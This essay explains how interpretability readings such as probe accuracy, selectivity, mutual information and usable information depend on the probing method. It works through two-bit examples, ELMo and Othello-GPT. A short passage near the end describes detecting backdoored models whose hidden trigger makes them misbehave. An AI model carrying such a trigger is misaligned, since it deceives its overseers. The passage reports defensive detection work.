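# How much a model's measured complexity depends on the probing method used

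## What it means to measure a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers design the training, but nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. This work is called interpretability, and many of its results are numbers. For example, a researcher may report that a classifier applied to a certain layer can tell nouns from verbs with 88% accuracy, or that a behaviour depends on about thirty components.

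Statements like these depend on both the network and the instrument used to measure it, though they sound like descriptions of the network alone. Here, an instrument is any procedure, including all its settings, that turns a network into a number or a description, called the instrument's reading. If changing a setting changes the reading while the network stays the same, it becomes unclear what the reading described.

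### Layers and activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the incoming vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

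hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l and h′ₗ is the vector once the attention module has made its addition. Applying the rule from the bottom up shows that the vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything that earlier modules added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

Researchers call these internal vectors activations or, in many papers, representations. Parameters stay fixed after training, while activations are computed anew for each input. Anyone with full access to a model can read every activation exactly and overwrite it during a computation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. So when two methods give different results for the same network, recording noise is not the reason, although too small a sample of inputs may be.

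### The instruments

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the network as f, its activations at layer l for an input x as fₗ(x), and the probe as g, which maps those activations to a prediction of the property. For example, f might judge whether a text is favourable while g predicts parts of speech. Belinkov treats the probe's accuracy as a function of the probe, its labelled training data, the network and the network's training data. The probe family is the set of functions from which g is chosen, such as all linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied linear probes to each layer of a network and found that the classes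 became steadily easier to separate linearly with depth. They explained this as an indirect effect of the last layer, where the network has to separate the classes linearly.

An attribution method gives each part of the input, or each internal component, a share of the responsibility for an output. The simplest version takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel of an image, which measures how much a slight change in that pixel would change the output. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

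Ablation and patching change the network's computation and record what happens. In ablation a researcher replaces a component's activation with a reference value, such as zero or the component's average. In patching the replacement is the activation that the network computed for a different input. Either way the effect of a set of components S on an input x is

s = M(output on x) − M(output on x with S replaced)

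where M is some score of the output, for instance how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. The researcher picks S, the replacement and M. Patching can also test a hypothesis about the algorithm inside a network. If the hypothesis assigns a variable to some component, it predicts how the output should change when that component receives its value from another input, and the share of cases in which the prediction comes true is the interchange intervention accuracy.

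A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a given behaviour. ACDC, an automatic search method, works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and removing it if the score changes by less than a threshold the user sets. Researchers usually check the resulting circuit for faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

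A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to approximate a model's activations h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values in z. A larger λ gives fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction. Some variants skip the penalty and keep only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150. The user also sets the dictionary size before training, so the number of features an SAE finds in a model depends partly on that choice.

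*A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (2026) points out that researchers who use probes, dictionaries, patches or circuit analyses have chosen some combination of representation, query, intervention and readout before they get any results.

### Why an untrained network is a natural control

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that returns a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Comparing the score with chance, the obvious test, is often misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through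 the network, averages the activations over each sentence, and trains a simple probe to predict whether the review was positive. The probe does better than chance even though the network is untrained.

Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can still detect a word like "awful". The probe learns about sentiment from its own labelled examples, and the network only has to preserve information about the words.

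An untrained network with the same architecture, measured with the same method on the same data, differs from the trained one only in its lack of training. If a measurement is equally high on both, we can't attribute it to training. The salmon paper considers cases hard when an effect is large compared with chance but small compared with a random network. It also suggests milder controls, such as a partly trained checkpoint or a network with only one block reset, each of which isolates a different contribution. All of these controls guard against false signals. A method can also miss real signals, so researchers need a positive control too, which is a case where a working method must detect a signal.

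### Four quantities called complexity

People who speak of a model's complexity, or of how complex its representation of something is, may have any of four quantities in mind.

Researchers who measure a neural network's complexity may mean how hard it is to read a property from the network's activations. They then measure either a probe's accuracy or how large a probe must be to reach a given accuracy. Each measurement covers one property.

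A neural network's complexity may mean the number of dimensions its activations fill. A thread winding through a room occupies three-dimensional space, but an ant on it can only move forwards or backwards. Similarly, activations can sit in a space of thousands of dimensions but locally vary in far fewer. The number of independent directions in which they locally vary is their intrinsic dimension. Measuring it requires a collection of inputs, but no labels or chosen property.

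A third usage concerns the parameters and leaves activations aside. After training, some changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and a network with many such harmless changes is degenerate. The local learning coefficient puts a number on this. Take all parameter settings near the trained one whose loss exceeds its loss by less than ε, and call their volume V(ε). As ε goes to zero,

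V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m a whole number that matters less, and λ the coefficient (no relation to the SAE penalty). With a single parameter w and a loss of w², an allowance of 0.0001 leaves w an interval of length 0.02. With a loss of w⁴ the interval is ten times as long. The coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, and the flatter valley counts as the simpler solution. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the coefficient distinguished models trained under different settings although their training losses were similar.

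Finally, complexity may mean how many components a behaviour needs, which is the size of a circuit.

These quantities describe different things: a property, a cloud of activations, a point in parameter space, and a behaviour. There is no reason to expect them to rise and fall together, so a claim that one model is "more complex" than another means little until we know which quantity it refers to.

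### Two bits and whether they differ

A small example shows how the same activations can give different readings. Suppose a layer's activations are two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The property of interest is whether they differ.

A linear probe outputs "differ" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Classifying (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) correctly requires w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, and adding the two gives b > 0. Classifying (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) correctly requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0, which gives b ≤ 0. Both conditions on b can't hold, so the probe gets at least one case wrong. It can get three of the four right, for example with w₁ = w₂ = −1 and b = 1, which fails only on (−1, −1).

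A small nonlinear probe can compute whether the bits x₁ and x₂ differ. It can do this with two hidden units that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their outputs add up to 2 when the bits differ and to 0 when they match.

Suppose the network also has a third activation, x₃ = x₁x₂. It equals −1 exactly when the bits differ, so a linear probe that uses only x₃ is always right.

| Activations | Best linear threshold probe | Small nonlinear probe |
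|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 75% | 100% |
| x₁, x₂, x₁x₂ | 100% | 100% |

The third coordinate added no information, because it can be computed from x₁ and x₂, and both sets of activations determine the property completely. The 75% figure is the score of the best possible linear classifier. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, gives zero weights here and does no better than chance, because the four cases push the weights equally in opposite directions. Even with the same network, layer and probe family, the measured accuracy can therefore be 75% or 50%, depending on how the probe's weights are found.

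The two-number representation "contains" the property in the sense that the activations determine it. In the same sense, the retina contains the identity of every object in view. Neuroscientists call the mistake of making too much of this "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) note in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. The nonlinear probe had to compare the bits itself when the representation had two numbers, but with three, the network had already compared them and the probe only had to read off the result. In the three-number case, "contains" means that the network has computed the property and represented it in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

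The stronger sense has its own difficulty, because a linear probe is supposed to stand in for whatever part of the network reads the layer next, but most steps between layers are nonlinear, as Ivanova and colleagues note. An MLP after that layer could compare x₁ and x₂ itself, as the small probe did. Ivanova and colleagues ask researchers to justify restricting a probe to linear functions when they use it to measure usability.

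Neither probe shows whether the property affects the network's output, since the later layers might not use x₃. A researcher could test this by flipping the sign of x₃, leaving x₁ and x₂ unchanged, and checking whether the output changes. This test also has a drawback, because it puts the network in a state such as (+1, +1, −1), which no input produces.

### The question and three answers

In the example, the dependence on the instrument is easy to see because everything else is visible, but in a real model it can go unnoticed for a long time. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, a preprint, the independent researcher Vera Zúñiga (2026) arranged tokens in a ring and had a language model repeatedly redraw each one from its neighbours. As the temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are) fell, the ring froze at a sharp and reproducible point,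 between 0.4343 and 0.4391. The preprint concludes that this transition is a property of the probe, and Zúñiga reports having mistaken readings of this kind for facts about models for four months. The frozen ring was mostly newline characters, and placing one beginning-of-text token in front of the model's input cut the most common token's share from 74.4% to 24.1% without changing any parameters. Models built to fill in masked words showed no transition at all. However, another model, gpt2-medium, did not freeze under the original procedure either, which complicates the conclusion slightly. The effect required both this procedure and a certain kind of model.

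Vera Zúñiga proposes holding the procedure fixed while varying the model, then holding the model fixed while varying the procedure, to see which readings change. Another reading from the same ring, the rate at which a one-token difference between two rings grows, passed part of this test. It rose from −0.0185 at training step 256 to +0.1923 at step 1000 under the same procedure, so the change had to come from the model. Yet the rate did not rank different models in any stable order, which shows that a reading can be informative for one comparison and useless for another.

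Researchers disagree about what a reading describes. Some hold that it should describe the model alone, so variation with the instrument is an error to remove. One way to remove it is to subtract the probe's accuracy on a control task from its accuracy on the real task. In the control task, each word type has a fixed random label, which the probe can only memorise. The difference is called the probe's selectivity. Others hold that a reading always describes a model and an observer together. On this view, an observer limited to weighted sums really can extract less from the two-number activations, and there is nothing to correct. The technical term for what a given observer can extract is usable information. Still others hold that both kinds of reading are irrelevant to explaining what a model does, because only interventions show what information it uses.

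A reading that depends on the instrument can still be objective. A table is 2 long in metres and about 6.6 long in feet, and its length is objective once the unit is stated. "75% for the best linear threshold probe" is objective in the same way, because anyone can check it and will get the same figure. But a probing result needs more stated than a unit. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) proposes that researchers declare the target, the basis, the kind of access, the size of the interventions, the range of contexts and the intended use before they choose their measurements. The ends of the scale also need to be stated. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) places a probe's score between a floor, the score that restricted information about the target would already give, and a ceiling, the score that full information would give. Moving more information into the restricted baseline raises the floor and shrinks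 the range above it. In the paper's chemistry and neuroscience examples, no unique line separates restricted from full information, and drawing the line elsewhere changes the quantity under study.

Unlike switching units of length, switching probes can change how representations rank. Metres convert into feet by a fixed factor, so any two tables rank in the same order in both units. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which simple and complex probes ranked representations in the same order, but he adds that the order may flip under selectivity. In the two-bit example, the linear probe ranks the three-number activations above the two-number ones, while the nonlinear probe gives both 100%, so the linear scores can't be calculated from the nonlinear ones.

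## The view that a reading should describe the model alone

When a probe predicts parts of speech from a network's activations with 97% accuracy, that accuracy may be partly due to what the probe itself learned from many thousands of labelled words. Researchers who want the reading to describe the network alone need to remove the probe's contribution, but they disagree about how strong the probe should be. Some recommend a probe too weak to learn the task on its own, while others recommend the strongest probe they can train, because a weak one misses information that the activations contain.

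### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argued for weak probes. They pointed out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input, whether or not the network learned anything relevant. They invented tasks with no linguistic content to find out how much a probe can do by itself.

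Their main real task was to label each word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the matching control task, they assigned a random tag to each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary), with common tags more likely than rare ones. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so if "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb everywhere. A probe can do well only by identifying the word from its activations and memorising the assigned tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never appeared in the training data, so even a probe that memorised every training word's tag would score slightly below 100%.

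Selectivity is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones. When selectivity is high, memorising words can't explain the probe's success, so its accuracy on the real tags is better evidence about the activations.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers that read each sentence in both directions. On the first layer they got these results, in per cent:

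| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. But the large MLP also learned almost 93% of the random tags, so it could have reached much of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered that accuracy by only a tenth of a point and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way of constraining probes, made the large MLP slightly less selective.

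The more surprising result came from comparing ELMo's two layers.

| Layer | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Both probes have higher selectivity on the second layer, whereas earlier studies had concluded from accuracy that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, so a probe on the first layer can rely on it. The linear probe's scores on the random tags, which work out to 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, fit this explanation.

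This is the best argument for weak probes, because accuracy alone would have hidden the difference. But selectivity also depends on the probe. In the first table, it ranges from 4.5 to 33.0 on one layer of one network. The ranking of the layers can also change with the probe. When Hewitt and Liang had probes find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, while an MLP had −1.0 and 1.4. They nevertheless describe the second layer's advantage in selectivity as consistent across probes and tasks.

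Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. The second comparison seems more accurate, but it gives up some of the original aim of describing the model alone, because we can't separate the probe's contribution to a reading from the model's.

Control tasks are also limited in scope. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. Words recur between the training and test data, so a probe can score above chance by memorising their tags, but whole sentences rarely recur. Every probe would therefore score at chance on random sentence labels, and we would learn nothing about the probe by subtracting that score.

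### Using the network as its own probe

An MLP probe adds parameters that can learn the task themselves. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, removed parameters instead. They kept BERT's weights fixed, multiplied parts of them by masks (numbers between 0 and 1), and trained the masks to perform a linguistic task, with a penalty for every mask that stayed above zero. The result is a subnetwork that does the task with a small classification layer on top.

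On dependency parsing with trained BERT, the subnetwork probe scored 86.9% and an MLP probe scored 76.7%. When Cao and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random ones, the subnetwork probe fell to 39.8% and the MLP to 42.8%. The gap between the probes on the random network was wider for recognising names of people and places, where the subnetwork probe scored 30.8% and the MLP 53.3%. On both tasks the subnetwork probe found more than the MLP in the trained network and less in the random one, which is what advocates of weak probes want. Part-of-speech tagging fits this pattern less well, because the subnetwork probe also scored higher than the MLP on the random network, by 71.5% to 69.2%.

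The masks can be very coarse. A single on-or-off choice for each of the 72 large weight matrices that Cao and colleagues masked in BERT still gave high accuracy on tagging and parsing. Not counting the classification layer, that is 72 bits of freedom, which is too few to encode much grammar.

However, a network with parts switched off may compute something that the intact network never computes. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mask alone made a trained image classifier perform new tasks. A high score therefore shows that the trained weights contain a solution that is easy to isolate by masking, but not that the intact network uses it.

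### Strong probes and mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, have a different idea of what a probe should measure. In their view, asking how much a representation "knows" about a property means asking how much it reduces our uncertainty about that property. In information theory, this quantity is called mutual information.

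Let T be the property, such as a word's tag, and R the activations. The entropy H(T) measures our uncertainty about the tag before we see anything, and H(T | R) measures what remains once we have seen the activations. Then

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A probe helps because we can't compute H(T | R) directly. Given activations r, the probe assigns a probability q(t | r) to each tag t. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log q for the correct tag, equals

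H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the true distribution of tags given the activations, and the KL divergence measures how far q is from p. KL is never negative. The probe's cross-entropy therefore overestimates the remaining uncertainty, and H(T) minus the cross-entropy underestimates the mutual information. The size of the error is exactly the KL term. Among any set of probes, the one with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest estimate, and how complex it is doesn't matter.

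The two-bit example supports this view. Whether x₁ and x₂ differ is one bit of uncertainty, and the activations remove all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. Logistic regression on x₁ and x₂ gives each answer a probability of one half, so its cross-entropy is one bit and its estimate of the information is zero. The small nonlinear probe gives the correct figure of one bit, and on this view the linear probe's reading is an error.

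Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if the activations contain the information it needs.

They also object to control tasks themselves. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the task doesn't resemble language. A lookup table with no trained parameters solves it. Rewarding selectivity therefore rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although anyone who learns a language has to memorise many words.

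The two sides interpret the same mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang's MLP mistook singular proper names ending in -s, such as "Environmental Systems", for plurals more often than the linear probe did. They suspected that the MLP was combining clues that are separate in the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall, so avoiding them increases the risk of misjudging what the representation contains. Both could be right, since a probe can be more accurate overall and still learn a rule that the network doesn't contain.

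### What a perfect probe would measure

The mutual-information argument runs into trouble when we follow it to the end. Let S be the sentence from which the network computes R. The information that S and R together carry about T splits up in two ways:

I(T; S) + I(T; R | S) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R)

The second term on the left is what the activations add for someone who already has the sentence. They add nothing, because the network computes them from the sentence, so this term is zero. That leaves

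I(T; S) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R) ≥ I(T; R)

A representation holds no more information about a property than its input does (the data-processing inequality). The term I(T; S | R) is the information about the property that the sentence adds for someone who already has the activations. If we could reconstruct the sentence from the activations, it would add nothing, and the activations would hold as much information about the property as the sentence does.

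Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT meets this condition. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic and reason that two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same activations, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. BERT's activations therefore contain as much information about grammar as the raw sentence does.

The same holds for any network that gives every sentence its own activations, including one with random weights. A perfect probe would return the same number for all of them. It would also return the same number for both of ELMo's layers, if each gives different sentences different activations, and for both versions of the two-bit example. A perfect probe would remove the probe's influence from the reading, as the strong-probe camp intended, but it would also remove the network's influence. Pimentel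 and colleagues themselves write that a perfect probe gives insights about language "and not about the actual representations".

They try to recover a useful comparison with control functions. A control function c takes the activations and returns something with less information in it. For example, it can work out which word the activations belong to and return a fixed vector for that word, discarding everything about the sentence around it. The gain is the information lost along the way:

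G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

To estimate it, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each case with randomly chosen settings and kept the best. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the probe on fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, left 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy, which is small for a network known for its use of context.

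In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality, because discarding information can't reduce uncertainty. Yet the estimate was negative in six of the eleven languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to limited training data. The estimated gain is the difference between two cross-entropies, each with its own error, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the estimate is good only when the two probes fit their data about equally well. For Turkish the fastText probe evidently fit better. So even when researchers look for the strongest possible probe, their estimate still depends on how well their probes fit the data.

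With perfect probes, the gain would again not depend on the network. It would equal the information that the surrounding sentence adds to the word itself, which is a fact about English or Turkish. Belinkov reports that later work found control tasks and control functions to be almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. The camps therefore disagree less about baselines than their polemics suggest, but they still disagree about how strong a probe should be.

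The bound that the input sets is useful in *How High Is 0.6?*, where it serves as the ceiling on a probe's score. One test case is a transformer that combines the results of several studies, a task simple enough to calculate the ceiling exactly. With noisier data, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so most of the drop came from the data rather than from a worse representation.

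This separates changes in the data from changes in the network, which neither camp's original method does, but the reading still depends on the probe. If the network had kept all the relevant information, a perfect probe would always recover 100% of it, so a figure of 78% means either that the network lost some of the information or that the probes couldn't recover it.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

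Both sides focus on the size of the probe and don't question which property it is trained to detect. Research on a small game-playing network shows why that is risky.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. The network received only lists of moves, such as D3 followed by E3, without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

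To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they misclassified on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form.

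The experiment was careful. It found the board with the stronger probe, as Pimentel and colleagues would have advised, and a comparison with an untrained network showed that the probe alone didn't account for the result. The conclusion about linear form still depended on something else.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their paper compares the probes as follows:

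| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | empty, black, white | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | empty, black, white | 98.7% |
| Linear | empty, mine, yours | 99.6% |

The two-bit example explains the table. For an occupied square, let x₁ be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let x₂ be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when x₁ and x₂ match and white when they differ. A linear probe can't determine from the two bits whether they match. A nonlinear probe can, so it recovered the colours from a network that had stored something else.

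The linear probe's score for black and white is also close to what this account predicts. Always answering "empty" is right for about 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time.

The result thus depends on the labels and the choice of positions as well as the probe family. On Black's turns, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear probe trained and tested only on those turns should find the colours easily. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly held for colour labels applied to positions from both players' turns, but not for labels relative to the player whose turn it was.

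Nanda and colleagues have evidence for their labels beyond the probe's score. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's, which makes sense if the network works in terms of "mine" and "yours". Adding the probe's directions to the activations also changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.10 errors after the edit, compared with 2.72 without it. However, edits based on the nonlinear black-and-white probe did almost as well, with 0.12 errors, so this test alone wouldn't have shown which labels were better.

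Later studies have supported the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same relative labels in a separately trained network and reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network also keeps a second copy of the board. It trained a linear probe that reached 99.4%, erased the directions that the probe used, and trained a second probe on what remained. The second probe scored 33%, which the paper treats as chance and as confirmation that the representation is unique. But the second probe was also linear, so the test rules out only a second linear copy. It would have missed a copy encoded in whether bits match or differ, just as Li and colleagues' linear probes missed the colours.

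Probes with 99% accuracy may still miss some of the structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes can decode the board without treating squares and colours as distinct concepts. Each probe learns its own square independently, so the probes' scores don't show whether the network represents "mine" on A4 and "mine" on H6 in a related way.

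### Why linear, and why information

Networks compute nonlinearly, so they may well store things that a linear probe can't read. This is the obvious objection to weak probes, and Hewitt and Liang's own results support it. Even among probes tuned for selectivity, the most accurate on the dependency task was an MLP with two hidden layers, at 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe and 90.5% for an MLP with one hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may sometimes be the better choice.

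There are two good replies. One is that a linear reading can be traced back to its sources. Because a transformer's modules add their outputs to the token vector, a linear probe's weighted sum along a direction w splits into separate parts (again leaving out rescaling):

w · h_L = w · h₀ + Σ w · Attn + Σ w · MLP

where the sums run over the layers up to L. Each module has a definite share in the reading, and a researcher can find out which ones wrote the information. Nanda and colleagues used this to show how the network marks a square as empty. The direction for "empty" was close to the opposite of what the first layer's attention heads write when somebody plays on that square. A nonlinear probe generally gives no such breakdown.

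The other reply is that the network itself computes weighted sums. A neuron in an MLP multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up before applying a nonlinear function, so every neuron in the next layer can directly use a feature that lies along one direction. Nanda and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why linear representations arise, but leave a full explanation to later work.

Neither reply makes "linear" a property of the network alone. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but someone looking for squared distance, which Newton's law of gravitation uses, would call it linear.

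One objection to strong probes is that mutual information can't distinguish a useful representation from any other lossless encoding of the same input. Pimentel and colleagues largely accept this. They grant that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract than it is in a raw sentence, and that simple probes may reveal whether the information is in a form that later users of the activations can exploit. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously, which they say must be harder than counting a probe's layers. About ELMo's layers, they say only that information may be more accessible in one than in another without being absent from either. That is a fair correction to anyone who takes a low linear score to mean that information is absent, but they don't measure how accessibility differs between the layers.

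Researchers now mostly prefer simple probes, though for more modest reasons than in 2019. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to use the least expressive probe that will do, to report control-task baselines, and to be cautious when an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails. In that case the property may be present in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from other features. They also warn that a very flexible probe can appear to construct a property out of noise, probably because the test set is too small to expose the error. In Othello-GPT, the MLP probe did compute the property from other features, since it worked out colour from ownership and turn. Such a result can still be a useful clue, because this one showed researchers that the model represented the board.

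The survey's defence of simple probes is strongest where nobody needs to know how the network works. It describes an experiment on models with a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave. A single direction in the activations, computed from a few contrasting prompts unrelated to the trigger, separated triggered from normal inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. A detector like this only has to keep working on new inputs, whether or not the direction is the network's own way of representing anything.

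Barez and colleagues consider it appropriate to use probing to compare how strongly different layers encode a property, but not to conclude from a low score that the property is missing. The Othello results support their warning about low scores. Their approval of comparing layers seems too generous given the ELMo results, where the layer that scored higher depended on whether the measure was accuracy or selectivity.

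## The view that a reading describes model and observer together

Hewitt and Liang tried to subtract the probe's contribution from a reading, and supporters of mutual information hoped a perfect probe would eliminate it. Other researchers keep that contribution and include the probe family in the definition of the quantity, so a reading measures how much a given kind of observer can extract from a given set of activations. These researchers disagree about whether to count only how well the observer's best probe predicts, or also how much effort it takes to find that probe.

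### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. By Shannon's definition, an encrypted message has as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is close to useless. So they let the definition depend on V, the set of prediction rules that the observer may use. In probing, V is the probe family. Each rule f takes the activations x and returns a probability for every possible value of the property Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is

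H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

where inf, the infimum, is the lowest value that the average can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who has to predict without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V must include the option of ignoring X, so the difference is never negative. Usable information equals mutual information for an observer whose V contains every possible function. It equals the variance in Y that linear regression explains for an observer limited to linear functions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size.

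In the two-bit example, H_V(Y) is one bit. The best logistic regression fit is the constant ½, which also gives a loss of one bit, so the usable information for logistic regression is 0 bits. For a small nonlinear probe, it is 1 bit. Under this definition both figures are correct, because usable information is defined relative to the observer. Supporters of mutual information count the 0 as an error.

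A linear probe can reach 75% accuracy on the same activations even though the reading is 0 bits. Logistic regression turns the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for "differ". With weights of −1 and −1 and b = 1, the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.73 in three cases and 0.05 in the fourth. Accuracy counts the fourth case as one mistake in four, but its logarithmic loss is large because the probe is confident in the wrong answer. This raises the average loss to 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing.

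Suppose we change the family slightly, so that the probe still divides the cases with a straight line but can assign any probability to each side. The line described above puts (+1, +1) alone on one side, where the observer can be certain. On the other side, the two values differ in two of the three cases, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty there and 0.69 bits on average. This observer gets 0.31 bits.

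| Probe family | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₂, x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Straight line with a free probability on each side | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Small nonlinear probe | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Calling a probe linear therefore does not fully describe the observer. A researcher also has to state how the probe turns its raw outputs into probabilities and how it is scored.

The table's last column shows the benefit of the definition, since adding x₁x₂ raises the usable information for logistic regression from 0 to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at one bit. Usable information breaks the data-processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage because a network can then create usable information by computing. This makes it meaningful to compare layers, which would be pointless with a perfect probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity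 via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that activations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form may hold much total information but little usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) values the definition for its common scale of bits and calls it an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

### What activations add to a baseline

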